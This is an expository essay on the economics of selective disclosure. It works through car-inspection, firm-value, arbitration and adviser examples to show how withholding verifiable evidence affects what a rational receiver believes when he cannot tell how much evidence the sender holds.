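# Selective Disclosure of Evidence When the Receiver Does Not Know How Much the Sender Holds

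## How can a sender who never lies still mislead?

Selective disclosure means showing some true evidence and withholding the rest. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) opens with three examples: journalists choose which events to report about a candidate, defense lawyers choose what to put before the court, and firms choose which features of a product to advertise. None of them has to say anything false. Economists study the practice with models called disclosure games or evidence games, mainly to find out how much a listener can work out from what is missing.

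In a disclosure game, a sender holds evidence and wants a receiver to believe a claim as strongly as possible, whether or not it is true. The receiver wants to judge the claim accurately and acts on that judgment.

In one example, the sender is selling a used car and the receiver is a potential buyer. Independent mechanics have inspected the car, and each has signed a report that either passes or fails it. The reports the seller has are her pool, and N is the number of reports in it. She can show or withhold any of them, but she can't forge or alter one. Economists call this kind of evidence verifiable. The buyer wants to know whether the car is good or bad. His posterior is the probability he assigns to the car being good after seeing what she shows him.

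What the seller shows and how the buyer interprets it depend on each other, so they have to be worked out together. In an equilibrium, the seller makes the best choice open to her given how the buyer reads reports, and the buyer's reading correctly allows for how sellers choose. He can't see which reports a particular seller holds, but he knows how sellers in general decide what to show. So if a seller can still mislead him in equilibrium, it isn't because he is gullible.

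### Unraveling

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) both conclude that a seller who never lies ends up hiding nothing that matters, so long as the buyer knows what there is to hide.

Grossman's example is a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. He may state any true lower bound, or say nothing. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers can reason this way without past experience of the seller, and he reveals the number even without competitors. Grossman chose a monopolist with no repeat customers because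 the temptation to mislead is greatest in that case.

Suppose a car buyer knows that there are exactly three mechanics' reports on the car. Half of all cars are good, and each mechanic independently passes a good car with probability 2/3 and a bad one with probability 1/3. A buyer who saw all three reports would put the chance that the car is good at 8/9 after three passes, 2/3 after two, 1/3 after one and 1/9 after none.

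If every seller keeps quiet, the buyer learns nothing and his belief in each car stays at 1/2. But a seller with three passes can raise it to 8/9 by opening her drawer, and a seller with two can raise it to 2/3, so both do. The sellers who are still silent have one pass or none. The buyer can work this out, so his belief in a silent seller's car drops to 7/27. That is less than the 1/3 a seller with one pass can get by opening her drawer, so she opens it too. Only the seller with three fails is still silent, and the buyer's belief in her car is 1/9, the same as if she had opened her drawer.

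Economists call this chain of steps unraveling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the example of student grade averages spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their averages, the expected average of a silent student is 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then does better by revealing, which lowers the expected average of those still silent to 2.45, and so on down. Gieczewski and Titova (2026) summarize the argument in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* as "skepticism toward silence forces full revelation".

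Milgrom's proof is more compact than the chain. It also makes it easy to see what goes wrong when the buyer doesn't know N. Write x for everything the seller holds, r(x) for the report she makes, and θ for the quality of the product. The seller always has the option of showing everything, so in equilibrium she can't end up with less than full disclosure would give her:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

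A buyer who understands how sellers behave is right on average, so the average of what sellers get equals the buyer's prior expectation E[θ]. The average of what their evidence warrants is also E[θ]. Since one quantity is never below the other and their averages agree, every seller gets exactly what her evidence warrants, except in cases of probability zero.

The averaging holds for any buyer with correct expectations, but the inequality also assumes that a seller who shows everything can convince the buyer that nothing has been withheld. Milgrom acknowledged that his setup in effect lets the buyer verify statements like "I have reported everything I know." He suggested relaxing this assumption by making N random and impossible to verify, but did not explore the idea.

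In practice, receivers often don't know how much evidence the sender holds. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, points out that the data a company submits to a regulator may be easy to authenticate but are harder to check for completeness. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of new hedge funds, which trade their own money for a while before they open to outsiders. Investors don't observe when that trial period began, so a manager with a poor early record can start the published record later. Farina and colleagues also grant that senders often know the amount of evidence, N, when receivers do not, though they tell their experimental subjects what N is to control beliefs about it.

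### One report or three

With the rest of the car example unchanged, the seller now has either one report or three. Both are equally likely whatever the car's quality, and the buyer doesn't know how many the seller has.

Suppose a buyer expects full disclosure. If a seller with one pass and two fails shows all three reports, the buyer's belief is 1/3. If she shows only the pass, it is 2/3, because the buyer can't tell her from a seller whose only report is a pass. She therefore hides the fails, so full disclosure is not an equilibrium.

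When the buyer knew N, a seller whom he grouped with worse sellers could always separate herself by showing something they couldn't match. The seller with only a single pass can't do this, so the chain doesn't start again. She has already shown all she has, and a seller with one pass and two hidden fails can make the same report. To separate herself, she would have to prove that she is hiding nothing, and she can't.

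Suppose every seller shows all her passes and none of her fails. This strategy is usually called sanitization, which goes back to models by the economist Hyun Song Shin. To see what the buyer should believe, consider 108 cars, 54 good and 54 bad. Half of each kind have one report and half have three.

| What the seller holds | Good cars | Bad cars | Belief if the buyer saw everything | Belief under sanitization |
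|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report: a pass | 18 | 9 | 2/3 | 8/15 |
| One report: a fail | 9 | 18 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| Three reports: three passes | 8 | 1 | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| Three reports: two passes | 12 | 6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Three reports: one pass | 6 | 12 | 1/3 | 8/15 |
| Three reports: no passes | 1 | 8 | 1/9 | 5/18 |

The last column comes from adding up the sellers who make the same report. A seller who shows nothing has either one fail or three. Those sellers have 9 + 1 = 10 good cars and 18 + 8 = 26 bad ones, so the posterior is 10/36, or 5/18. A seller who shows one pass may have nothing else or may be hiding two fails. Those sellers have 18 + 6 = 24 good cars and 9 + 12 = 21 bad ones, so the posterior is 24/45, or 8/15. Two passes give 12/18, or 2/3, and three give 8/9.

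Sanitization, in which sellers show every pass and hide every fail, can be an equilibrium. Each pass raises the buyer's posterior that the car is good, so no seller gains by withholding one. Because no seller shows fails under sanitization, the buyer has no pattern of behavior to tell him what a disclosed fail means. If he takes a lone fail as a sign that the seller is hiding two more, he puts the probability that the car is good at 1/9, and sellers keep their fails hidden.

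The buyer could read a lone fail more charitably, as the seller's only report, which would put the probability that the car is good at 1/3. A seller whose only report is a fail would then rather show it than stay silent and leave the buyer's belief at 5/18. But a seller with three fails would also show one and withhold the other two, and once both sellers do this, the buyer's belief after a lone fail falls back to 5/18. The two readings lead sellers to show different reports, but the buyer ends up with the same belief about each seller.

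Not every choice is so harmless. Gieczewski and Titova trace the "severe multiplicity" of equilibria in disclosure games to exactly this freedom in reading messages that nobody sends. (The car has odder equilibria too. In one of them the buyer treats a lone pass as a sign of two hidden fails, and sellers with one pass therefore say nothing.)

### Who gains and who loses

A seller whose only result is a pass hides nothing, but the buyer's belief that her car is good still falls from 2/3 to 8/15 because she can't show that she has no other results. Of the 45 sellers who report just one pass, 18 are hiding two fails, and the buyer's belief in their cars rises from 1/3 to 8/15. Among sellers who report nothing, the belief falls from 1/3 to 5/18 for those with one fail and rises from 1/9 to 5/18 for those with three.

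The buyer's uncertainty about how many reports a seller holds does not affect sellers with two or three passes. Only a seller with three reports can show two, so a buyer who sees two passes knows that a third report exists and can guess what it contains. Unraveling still works whenever the buyer can tell that a report is missing.

So sellers with small pools lose, whether their evidence is good or bad, and sellers with large pools of mostly bad evidence gain. Gao finds a similar pattern in a model of very large datasets. Compared with full information, voluntary disclosure hurts senders with little data or a favorable state and helps senders with a lot of data, because those with a lot of data can drop observations when the state is low.

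The gains and losses cancel exactly. Among the 45 sellers who show one pass, 27 lose 2/15 each and 18 gain 1/5 each, or 3.6 on both sides. Among the 36 silent sellers, 27 lose 1/18 each and 9 gain 1/6 each, or 1.5 on both sides. Over all 108 cars the average posterior is 1/2, as it would be under full disclosure, and no reporting habit that the buyer understands can make him too optimistic on average. This is the averaging half of Milgrom's proof, and it doesn't depend on N. Without the inequality that completes the proof, some sellers can do better than under full disclosure, but only if others do worse.

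If the price of a car moved in proportion to the buyer's belief, sellers as a group would not care whether they could hide reports. Hiding would shift money from some sellers to others and leave the average price unchanged. Smith similarly observes that in financial markets with risk-neutral investors, a firm's disclosure policy has no effect on its expected price. Each seller with failing reports still hides them, because by then she knows what her reports contain.

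Hiding fails helps the seller on average only through its effect on what the buyer does. Suppose the buyer can't haggle and buys the car whenever his posterior that it is good is at least 1/2. Under full disclosure he buys 54 of the 108 cars. These are the cars that passed their only test and those that passed at least two of three. Under sanitization he buys 72. The additional 18 cars have one pass and two hidden fails, and 12 of them are bad. He makes the right decision (buying a good car or turning down a bad one) in 70 of the 108 cases, compared with 76 under full disclosure.

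The buyer knows all of this and still buys, because he can't tell the 18 cars he would turn down from the 27 he would want, and any one of the 45 is slightly more likely to be good than bad.

The opposite can easily happen. If the buyer requires a posterior of at least 3/5, he still buys 54 cars under full disclosure, because the cars he bought before all had posteriors of 2/3 or higher. Under sanitization, a lone pass gives a posterior of only 8/15, so he buys 27. Sanitization therefore halves the sellers' sales, but no seller can credibly give it up.

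A buyer who takes reports at face value, treating the items in front of him as everything the seller has, is much easier to mislead than the buyer described so far, who allows for hiding. He puts the probability that the car is good at 1/2 after silence, 2/3 after one pass, 4/5 after two and 8/9 after three. His average belief over the 108 cars is about 0.65, although only half of them are good. He buys all 108, because even silence leaves his belief at 1/2.

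### What the buyer expects the seller to hold

The even split between one report and three was a convenience. Let p be the chance that a seller has three. She then shows exactly one pass with probability (6 − 4p)/9 if the car is good and (3 + p)/9 if it is bad, so after one pass the posterior is

(6 − 4p)/(9 − 3p).

This falls steadily from 2/3 at p = 0 to 1/3 at p = 1. The posterior after silence, (9 − 8p)/(27 − 18p), also falls, from 1/3 to 1/9. After two or three passes, p makes no difference because the buyer already knows that the pool held three reports. The more evidence he expects a seller to have, the worse he thinks of a short report. Rappoport (2025) proves a general version of this in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*. The paper defines what it means for one receiver to expect more evidence than another, and proves that the definition is met exactly when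 the sender fares worse after every message.

A buyer who needs a posterior of at least 1/2 will buy after seeing a single pass if p is at most 3/5. If p is higher, his posterior is below 1/2 and he doesn't buy.

| Chance p that the seller has three reports | Belief after one pass | Cars bought | Right decisions | Right decisions under full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
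| 1/4 | 61% | 58% | 65.7% | 68.5% |
| 1/2 | 53% | 67% | 64.8% | 70.4% |
| 3/5 | 50% | 70% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| 3/4 | 44% | 38% | 68.1% | 72.2% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 74.1% | 74.1% |

Sales climb to 70% of all cars at p = 3/5 and drop to 30% just past it. At that point, sellers hiding two fails and sellers whose only report is a pass both lose their sales, and each group makes up a fifth of all sellers. From there up to p = 1, sellers as a group do worse than under full disclosure, which always sells half the cars.

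The buyer's decisions also get worse at first as sellers acquire more evidence. He is right in 66.7% of cases when every seller has one report, and in 64.4% when three-fifths of them have three. More inspections have taken place, but he sees only the favorable results, and a single pass may now come from a seller who is withholding two failures. His accuracy doesn't return to 66.7% until p, the share of sellers with three reports, reaches 9/13, or about 0.69.

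The buyer's loss from hidden results disappears at both ends of the table. Compared with full disclosure, his share of right decisions falls by p/9 for p up to 3/5 and by (1 − p)/6 above that, so the loss peaks at 1/15 and goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. When p is close to 0, a lone pass nearly always comes from a seller with nothing else, and the buyer is right to infer a probability of 2/3. When p is close to 1, a lone pass nearly always comes with two hidden fails, and he is right to infer a probability of 1/3. In Gao's large-dataset model, outcomes likewise approach those of full information as the receiver's uncertainty about the amount of data vanishes.

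The harm comes from the buyer's uncertainty about the size of the pool. A large pool does no harm if he knows it is large. When p is close to 1, full information returns, but only on average. The rare seller who has just one report, a pass, still falls from 2/3 to 1/3, but there are too few sellers like her to change the averages much.

### Zero items or one

The classic models of an unknown pool are simpler than the car example, because the sender has either one item or none. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, and Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider a manager who may or may not have learned what her firm is worth, and who can't prove it if she has learned nothing. In equilibrium, she reveals the value if it is at least some threshold T and otherwise stays silent. The silent managers are therefore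 a mix of those who know nothing, whose firms are worth the mean μ on average, and those who know that the value is below T. The threshold equals the price that investors pay after silence. If u is the chance that the manager knows nothing and F is the distribution of values, then u(μ − T) = (1 − u)∫F(x)dx, with the integral running up to T. For values spread evenly between 0 and 100, T is about 41 when u is 1/2 and about 31 when u is 1/5. As u falls to zero, so does T, and the manager reveals every value, which is full unraveling. Since T is always below the mean, the manager discloses mildly disappointing news and hides only the worst. This lowers the price of a firm whose manager knows nothing, from 50 to about 41 when u is 1/2. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, fit the model into a broader theory by treating ignorance as an infinite cost of disclosure and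 knowledge as a cost of zero. Smith thinks the model suits drug companies, whose trial results arrive at times that outsiders can't observe, better than it suits earnings forecasts, since it is hard to imagine a firm with nothing worthwhile to say about its own earnings.

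## How should a receiver read a report that contains only good news?

In the models of Dye and of Jung and Kwon, investors have reason to doubt a manager only when she stays silent, because any disclosure she makes reveals the exact value of her firm. Most good news is less complete. A drug company that announces one successful trial may have run no others, or it may be withholding unfavorable results. Hyun Song Shin wrote a series of models in which the sender knows only part of the truth, so the receiver has to discount good news as well as silence.

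### A firm with six possible values

Shin (1994), in *News Management and the Value of Firms*, considers a manager who never lies but wants the market to value her firm as highly as possible. Xu Jiang, in *Module 4* of a Duke University lecture course, works through a version in which the firm is worth $1 million, $2 million, and so on up to $6 million, all equally likely. For each value from $2 million to $6 million, the manager has a 0.6 chance, independent of the others, of learning whether the firm is worth at least that much. She can prove any answer she has learned, but she can't prove that she hasn't learned one.

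As with the car reports, full disclosure is not an equilibrium. Suppose she learns that the firm is worth at least $3 million but not at least $5 million. A market that expected her to disclose everything would pay $3.5 million if she disclosed both answers and $4.5 million if she left out the "no".

Under sanitization, the sender shows every "yes" and hides every "no" when the question is whether the firm is worth at least a given amount. The "yes" for the highest amount implies all the others, so each report is equivalent to a single claim that the firm is worth at least that amount.

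To price a firm after the report "at least $3 million", the market needs to know how likely that report is for each possible value of the firm. If the firm is worth exactly $3 million, the manager makes the report whenever she knows the answer to the $3 million question, which has probability 0.6. She hides any answers she knows to the higher questions, because they are all "no". If the firm is worth $4 million, she must also have missed the answer to the $4 million question, or she would have reported "at least $4 million". The probability is then 0.6 × 0.4. For $5 million it is 0.6 × 0.4², and for $6 million it is 0.6 × 0.4³.

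The 0.6 is common to all four and cancels, leaving weights of 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. These sum to 1.624, so the posterior is 0.616 for $3 million, 0.246 for $4 million, 0.099 for $5 million and 0.039 for $6 million. The market pays $3.56 million.

More generally, let xᵢ be the possible values, pᵢ their prior probabilities and θᵢ the chance that the manager learns whether the firm is worth at least xᵢ. Then

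Pr(x₃ | "at least x₃") = p₃ / [p₃ + (1 − θ₄)p₄ + (1 − θ₄)(1 − θ₅)p₅ + (1 − θ₄)(1 − θ₅)(1 − θ₆)p₆].

(When Jiang simplifies this formula, the factor 1 − θ₄ drops out of the last term. That would give 0.581 here instead of 0.616.)

Only about 16% of the managers who make this report learned none of the answers above $3 million. The other 84% are hiding at least one "no". A market that took the report at face value would assume that the manager was in the first group. The chance of being in that group is the same for all four values, so the market would give each value a probability of 1/4 and set the price at $4.5 million.

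As in the car example, sanitization is an equilibrium if the market reacts badly enough to a disclosed "no". *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin, 2006) uses the harshest possible reaction, in which the market assumes that a manager who shows any bad result knows everything about her firm and has no good results beyond those she has shown. Shin doesn't think managers hide every failure, which would run against conservative accounting, and he calls the strategy "a caricature, but one that captures a crucial ingredient."

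### Projects that go unmentioned

The model in Shin's *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003) is easier to apply, because the receiver only has to count the reported outcomes. A firm has N projects, and each succeeds with probability r. By the time the manager reports, she has learned the outcome of each project with probability θ. The market knows N, r and θ, but not how many outcomes she has learned.

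If she sanitizes, she mentions a project only when it has succeeded and she knows it. The chance that a project goes unmentioned is therefore 1 − θr. The chance that it goes unmentioned and has succeeded, or will succeed, is r(1 − θ). Dividing one by the other gives the probability q that an unmentioned project is a success:

q = r(1 − θ)/(1 − θr).

Suppose that r and θ are both 1/2, so that q is 1/3, and that a manager with ten projects reports four successes. The market expects a third of the other six to succeed, for a total of six successes. On average, two of those other six are failures she is hiding, and she knows nothing about the remaining four, half of which will succeed. A face-value reader would assume that she knows nothing about any of the six and would expect a total of seven successes.

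Before the report, the market expected five successes in total. A report of four successes is good news because it raises that expectation, but a report of two successes and no failures lowers it to about 4.7 and so is bad news. In general, a report raises the market's expectation only if it contains more than Nθr successes, the number the market expected the manager to be able to show, which is 2.5 here.

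A reader who takes reports at face value is again too optimistic. He expects five successes if the firm reports nothing, and adds half a success for each one reported. Over many such firms, his estimates average 6.25 successes, but the actual average is five. A reader who allows for hidden failures expects only 3.3 successes if the firm reports nothing, but adds two-thirds of a success for each one reported. He responds more strongly to good news because he thought worse of the project before hearing the news.

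The discount depends heavily on how much the market thinks the manager knows. With r fixed at 1/2, the table shows how the market interprets the same report of four successes from ten projects.

| Chance θ that the manager knows an outcome | Chance q that an unmentioned project is a success | Expected total after four reported successes |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 7.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
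| 0.5 | 0.33 | 6.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 4.5 |
| Close to 1 | 0 | 4.0 |

Like the car buyer, the market takes the report at face value when θ is close to 0 and assumes that every unmentioned project failed when θ is close to 1. The report of four successes stops being good news at θ = 0.8, where the market expects to hear of exactly four.

So a receiver who misjudges θ can make a large error even if he understands that the manager hides failures. If he thinks θ is 0.25 but it is 0.75, he expects 6.6 successes when he should expect 5.2.

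Outsiders can't observe θ directly, but they can test a prediction that Shin derives in *News Management*. Among otherwise identical firms, those with lower share prices relative to their earnings should have more positively skewed disclosures. A better-informed manager has more scope to select, which skews the disclosures, and the market discounts that manager's reports more, which lowers the share price. Jiang reports that Krishnan and colleagues confirmed the prediction in 1996.

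### What remains uncertain after the report

A report of few successes leaves the market less sure of what the firm is worth than a report of many. If a manager reports one success from ten projects, the market is still unsure about nine outcomes, compared with only two if she reports eight.

In Shin's model each success multiplies the firm's value by u, so after s reported successes the market pays uˢ(1 + q(u − 1))ᴺ⁻ˢ. If each success adds 10% to the firm's value and q is still 1/3, the standard deviation of the return from the report until all outcomes are known is about 13.7% after one reported success and 6.5% after eight.

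If investors dislike risk, they pay less for the more uncertain firm and earn a higher return on average for holding it. Low returns when a firm reports therefore tend to be followed by high ones, and the discussion-paper version of *Disclosures and asset returns* derives this negative correlation. The economist Fischer Black noticed in 1976 that share prices become more volatile after they fall. In his 2006 paper, Shin cites evidence from Rogers, Schrand and Verrecchia that strategic disclosure accounts for part of this rise in volatility.

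The 2006 paper also considers a market that doesn't know θ. In that market, a manager who reports many successes probably learns about her projects quickly, so her next report will probably contain a lot of information and move the price a lot. Risk-averse investors require a higher return to hold the shares through that report. But if she reveals more now, less uncertainty remains for later, and long-run returns are lower. Shin offers this as a rational explanation for why share prices tend to keep rising for some months after good news but do poorly over several years.

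This argument depends on managers still sanitizing when the market doesn't know θ. Shin admits that they may not, and shows only that they will if the range of possible values of θ is small enough. If the range is wide, a manager who knows little has a reason not to sanitize. The market discounts her report partly because it might have come from someone with far more to hide, so she could gain by showing that she isn't such a person, perhaps even by holding back a success. Better-informed managers might then copy her. Shin left open whether anyone could construct an example in which sanitization fails for this reason.

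### Two parties with opposite interests

In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994), an arbitrator decides how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. Both parties can submit verifiable evidence, but neither can prove how much evidence it has, so unraveling fails. Shin finds equilibria in which the arbitrator can still follow a simple rule based on a single probability distribution over the possible facts, with parameters for how well informed the two parties are likely to be.

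The six-value example shows how such a rule works. Suppose the right award is $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million, $5 million or $6 million, all equally likely. The plaintiff shows every "yes" she knows, and the defendant shows every "no" he knows. If she proves that the award should be at least $3 million and he proves that it should be less than $6 million, the arbitrator has to choose $3 million, $4 million or $5 million.

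If the right award is $3 million, the defendant must have missed two answers that would have helped him. If it is $4 million, the defendant and the plaintiff must each have missed one answer that would have helped their own side. If it is $5 million, the plaintiff must have missed two that would have helped her. Let θP and θD be the chances that the plaintiff and the defendant learn any given answer. Each $1 million step up from $3 million then multiplies the probability by (1 − θP)/(1 − θD).

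If the parties are equally well informed, this ratio is 1, and an arbitrator who awards the expected amount awards $4 million. He would award the same amount if he took both submissions at face value, because the two sides' omissions cancel. If the plaintiff learns each answer with probability 0.8 and the defendant with probability 0.2, the ratio is 1/4 and the award falls to about $3.29 million. If those probabilities are reversed, the award rises to about $4.71 million. The arbitrator resolves missing answers against the party more likely to know them, and in this sense that party bears the burden of proof.

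*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) uses the same idea to compare two ways of settling a dispute. Under the adversarial procedure the arbitrator hears the parties, and under the inquisitorial procedure he investigates for himself. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if his own investigation would leave the arbitrator as well informed as the parties are on average.

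A simple case shows where the advantage comes from. Take 100 disputes, in which the plaintiff is right in 50 and the defendant in 50. A plaintiff who is right can prove it with probability 0.8, and a defendant who is right can prove it with probability 0.4. In 40 of the disputes nobody proves anything. The plaintiff is right in only 10 of these, so the arbitrator rules for the defendant every time and makes 10 mistakes. If he investigated instead and found the answer with probability 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4, he would also have 40 unresolved disputes. But a failed investigation gives him no hint about who is right, and he would make 20 mistakes. (In this bare version the two procedures tie if the parties are equally well informed.)

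Shin (1996), in a working paper with the same title, attributes the advantage to increasing returns to a party's information. In the example, raising the defendant's figure from 0.4 to 0.8 would prevent no mistakes, because silence from both sides would become less informative as he learned more. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 would cut the mistakes from 10 to 5.

How a court interprets silence can also affect what evidence the parties produce. In *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, Demougin and Fluet (2007) describe a patient who sues a physician but has only limited evidence of negligence. If the court will find for the patient unless the physician responds, a physician with good evidence will produce it, so silence suggests negligence. If the court will dismiss the case on such limited evidence, the physician has no reason to pay for producing more, and his silence means little. Either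 practice can sustain itself. Demougin and Fluet argue that legal rules on the burden of proof are useful because they steer courts and litigants toward the better one.

Fluet and Lanzi (2021), in *Cross-Examination*, give a numerical example of a similar case. A patient has suffered harm after treatment, and on that fact alone the probability of poor care is 0.68. Half of all patients have an old medical record that shows whether they had a condition that could explain the harm. Patients submit a clean record and hide a damaging one. If a record exists, the defendant finds it with probability 0.7 and submits it if it helps him.

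If neither side submits a record, the probability of poor care falls to 0.62. The patient may be hiding an unfavorable record, but the defendant would probably have found and submitted it. If the defendant had no way of finding the record, the same formula would give only 0.52, because the defendant's silence would no longer be evidence that the patient has nothing to hide.

### When good news moves the price the wrong way

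Even a market that discounts correctly can move in the wrong direction after a particular report. In the ten-project example, suppose a manager knows that four projects have succeeded and six have failed. She reports only the four successes, and the market's expected number of successes rises from five to six. If she had reported all ten outcomes, it would have fallen to four.

*A Theory of Investors' Disclosure* (Gao and Lu, 2024) studies an outside investor who can bet on a rise or a fall in a company's share price before publishing what he has found. He may hold one piece of evidence or two, and the second helps to interpret the first. In the paper's example, receipts from a coffee chain show that customers are buying more items per order. This is good news if regular customers are spending more, but bad news if the chain is losing its less loyal ones.

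The investor always publishes the first piece, because silence would leave the price unchanged and earn him nothing. He can profit from a price move in either direction, whereas a manager in Dye's model can profit only from a high price. The investor publishes the second piece only if doing so moves the price further from its starting point than the first piece would alone. He therefore discloses extreme evidence in either direction and withholds moderate evidence.

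Suppose the chain's shares trade at 100. Given the receipts alone, their expected value is 125. The second piece of evidence reveals the true value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 250. Half of the investors who have the receipts also have the second piece, and nobody else will reveal the value. In equilibrium, when an investor publishes only the receipts, the price rises to about 121 rather than 125, because the investor might be withholding the second piece.

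An investor who learns that the true value is 90 could bet on a fall, publish everything and make 10 per share. But he makes 21 per share if he buys at 100, publishes only the receipts and sells at 121. The price then rises on true evidence, although the full evidence would have lowered it. The same happens whenever the true value is between about 79 and 100, which is true for roughly one in twelve of the investors who have both pieces. Gao and Lu stress that no one is systematically fooled, because 121 is the right price on average when an investor has published only the receipts.

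They also find that the market reacts less to such a report when it comes from a more competent investor. If 90% of the investors with the receipts also had the second piece, the price in this example would rise only to about 113, because the market would think it more likely that the investor had found the explanation and withheld it.

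## Why would a biased sender volunteer arguments against its own case?

Real persuaders sometimes disclose unfavorable evidence, which senders who sanitize never do. An advertisement for the database program dBase IV admitted that it cost more than its competitors and was worse at handling errors. Continental Airlines admitted to canceled flights and lost luggage while promoting a new commitment to quality. Dziuda (2006), in *Strategic Argumentation*, takes both examples from marketing research and asks whether a fully rational audience could give a biased sender a reason to do this. Such an audience can, if some senders are honest and it can't tell which. In the published version, Dziuda (2011) concludes that biased senders include arguments against their own side in every equilibrium of the model, even though these arguments don't influence the receiver.

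### An adviser who may be honest

Suppose an adviser is helping a client choose between two investments, Left and Right. L arguments favor Left and R arguments favor Right. The adviser knows all of them, but the client knows neither L nor R. He may not even know what to ask about, because he may not realize, for instance, that some investments come with tax breaks. He can check a tax break once the adviser mentions it, so her arguments are verifiable, but like the car seller, she can't prove that she has shown them all.

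The quality of Right is the share of arguments that favor it, R/(R + L). The client's belief is the quality he expects after reading the adviser's report, and he chooses Right if this belief reaches a threshold that depends on his tastes. The adviser doesn't know the threshold.

Some advisers are honest and show every argument. The others, whom Dziuda calls persuaders, want the client to choose Right whatever its quality, so they try to raise his belief about its quality as much as possible.

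Dziuda treats the numbers of arguments as continuous and sets the largest possible total to 1. A largest total of 100 is easier to picture, with R = 0.5 standing for 50 arguments. In the examples below, half of all advisers are persuaders, and every combination of L and R totaling at most 100 is equally likely.

Suppose an adviser has 50 arguments for Right and between 0 and 50 for Left, so the quality of Right lies between 1/2 and 1 and averages ln 2, or about 0.69. If persuaders sanitized, hiding all their Left arguments, a client who saw 50 Right arguments and no Left ones would conclude that the adviser was a persuader, since an honest adviser almost always has at least one Left argument. He would put the quality of Right at 0.69. If he saw one Left argument as well, he would conclude that the adviser was honest and put the quality at 50/51, or about 0.98. Any persuader with a Left argument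 would therefore want to show one.

So persuaders can't all sanitize. They can't all show exactly one Left argument either, because then the client would treat showing two as proof of honesty.

### How many Left arguments a persuader shows

Dziuda's proof first shows that, for a given number of Right arguments, the client holds the same belief after a few Left arguments as after none.

The client's belief in the persuader's case can't start by falling as the number of Left arguments in the report rises from zero. If it did, no persuader would show a few Left arguments when she could show none. Only honest advisers would send reports with a few, so the client would take those reports at face value and his belief after them would be close to 1. His belief after a report with no Left arguments would have to be even higher, which is impossible because persuaders with plenty of Left arguments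 would be sending that report.

The client's belief can't start by rising either. If it did, persuaders would show some Left arguments whenever they had any, and only an adviser who had none would send a report with none. The client's belief after that report would already be 1, so it couldn't rise.

The belief therefore stays flat up to some cap on the number of Left arguments, which Dziuda writes as λ. Only honest advisers go beyond the cap, so just past it the client's belief is the face-value figure, R/(R + λ). If this were higher than the flat belief, persuaders would go past the cap too. If it were lower, the client would be too optimistic about a report exactly at the cap, because every adviser who sends it has at least λ Left arguments. The two must therefore be equal:

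R/(R + λ) = Pr(honest) × E[quality | L ≤ λ] + Pr(persuader) × E[quality].

The probabilities are those the client holds after seeing R Right arguments and at most λ Left ones. An honest adviser sends such a report only if she has at most λ Left arguments, but a persuader sends one regardless of how many she has, so the last term has no condition on L.

For R = 0.5, an honest adviser has at most λ Left arguments with probability 2λ, and the average quality of Right in those cases is ln(1 + 2λ)/2λ. With equal numbers of honest advisers and persuaders, the equation becomes

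1/(1 + 2λ) = [ln 2 + ln(1 + 2λ)]/(1 + 2λ).

The numerators have to match, so 1 + 2λ = e/2. The cap λ is e/4 − 1/2, or about 0.18, and the belief is 2/e, or about 0.736.

A persuader with 50 Right arguments therefore shows all of them and at most 18 Left ones, and the client's belief is 0.736 whether she shows 18 or none. If an adviser shows more than 18 Left arguments, the client knows she is honest and takes the report at face value. For example, after 50 Right arguments and 30 Left ones, his belief is 50/80, or 0.625. If there were no honest advisers, his belief after 50 Right arguments would be 0.693.

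The persuader has no reason to hold back Right arguments, because the flat belief rises with R, from about 0.46 after 20 Right arguments to about 0.86 after 70.

### Why the client ignores the Left arguments

If the adviser has shown everything, an extra Left argument means Right is worse. If she hasn't, it suggests she is hiding fewer Left arguments. These two effects cancel up to the cap.

Many patterns of hiding would make them cancel. Dziuda selects the one that remains when hiding arguments carries a small penalty. In that pattern, persuaders with no more Left arguments than the cap show everything. Above the cap, the more Left arguments a persuader has, the fewer she shows. The table gives the figures for an adviser with 50 Right arguments.

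| Left arguments shown | Quality of Right if the adviser is hiding nothing | Left arguments she has if she is hiding some | Quality of Right in that case | Client's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.91 | about 40 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.83 | about 30 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 18 | 0.74 | 18 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A one-sided report comes from an adviser with either an excellent case or a very poor one, while a more balanced report comes from an adviser whose case is closer to the average.

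An individual persuader gains nothing by showing Left arguments, since the client's belief would still be 0.736 if she dropped them all from her report. But if persuaders in general stopped showing Left arguments, the client would begin to treat a few of them as proof of honesty, and a persuader would then gain by showing some.

The model has infinitely many equilibria, and these figures come from the one in which the client's belief never jumps when the report changes slightly. In the others, his belief stays the same over some ranges of R and then jumps. Dziuda proves that the others are all less informative, and that none remains an equilibrium if hiding arguments lowers the adviser's payoff by a small fixed amount. In these equilibria, persuaders still show some Left arguments, and the client still bases his belief on the number of Right ones unless he can tell that the adviser is honest.

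### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose the client wants to choose Right if at least half of all the arguments favor it. In the example, his belief reaches 1/2 once he has seen about 23 Right arguments.

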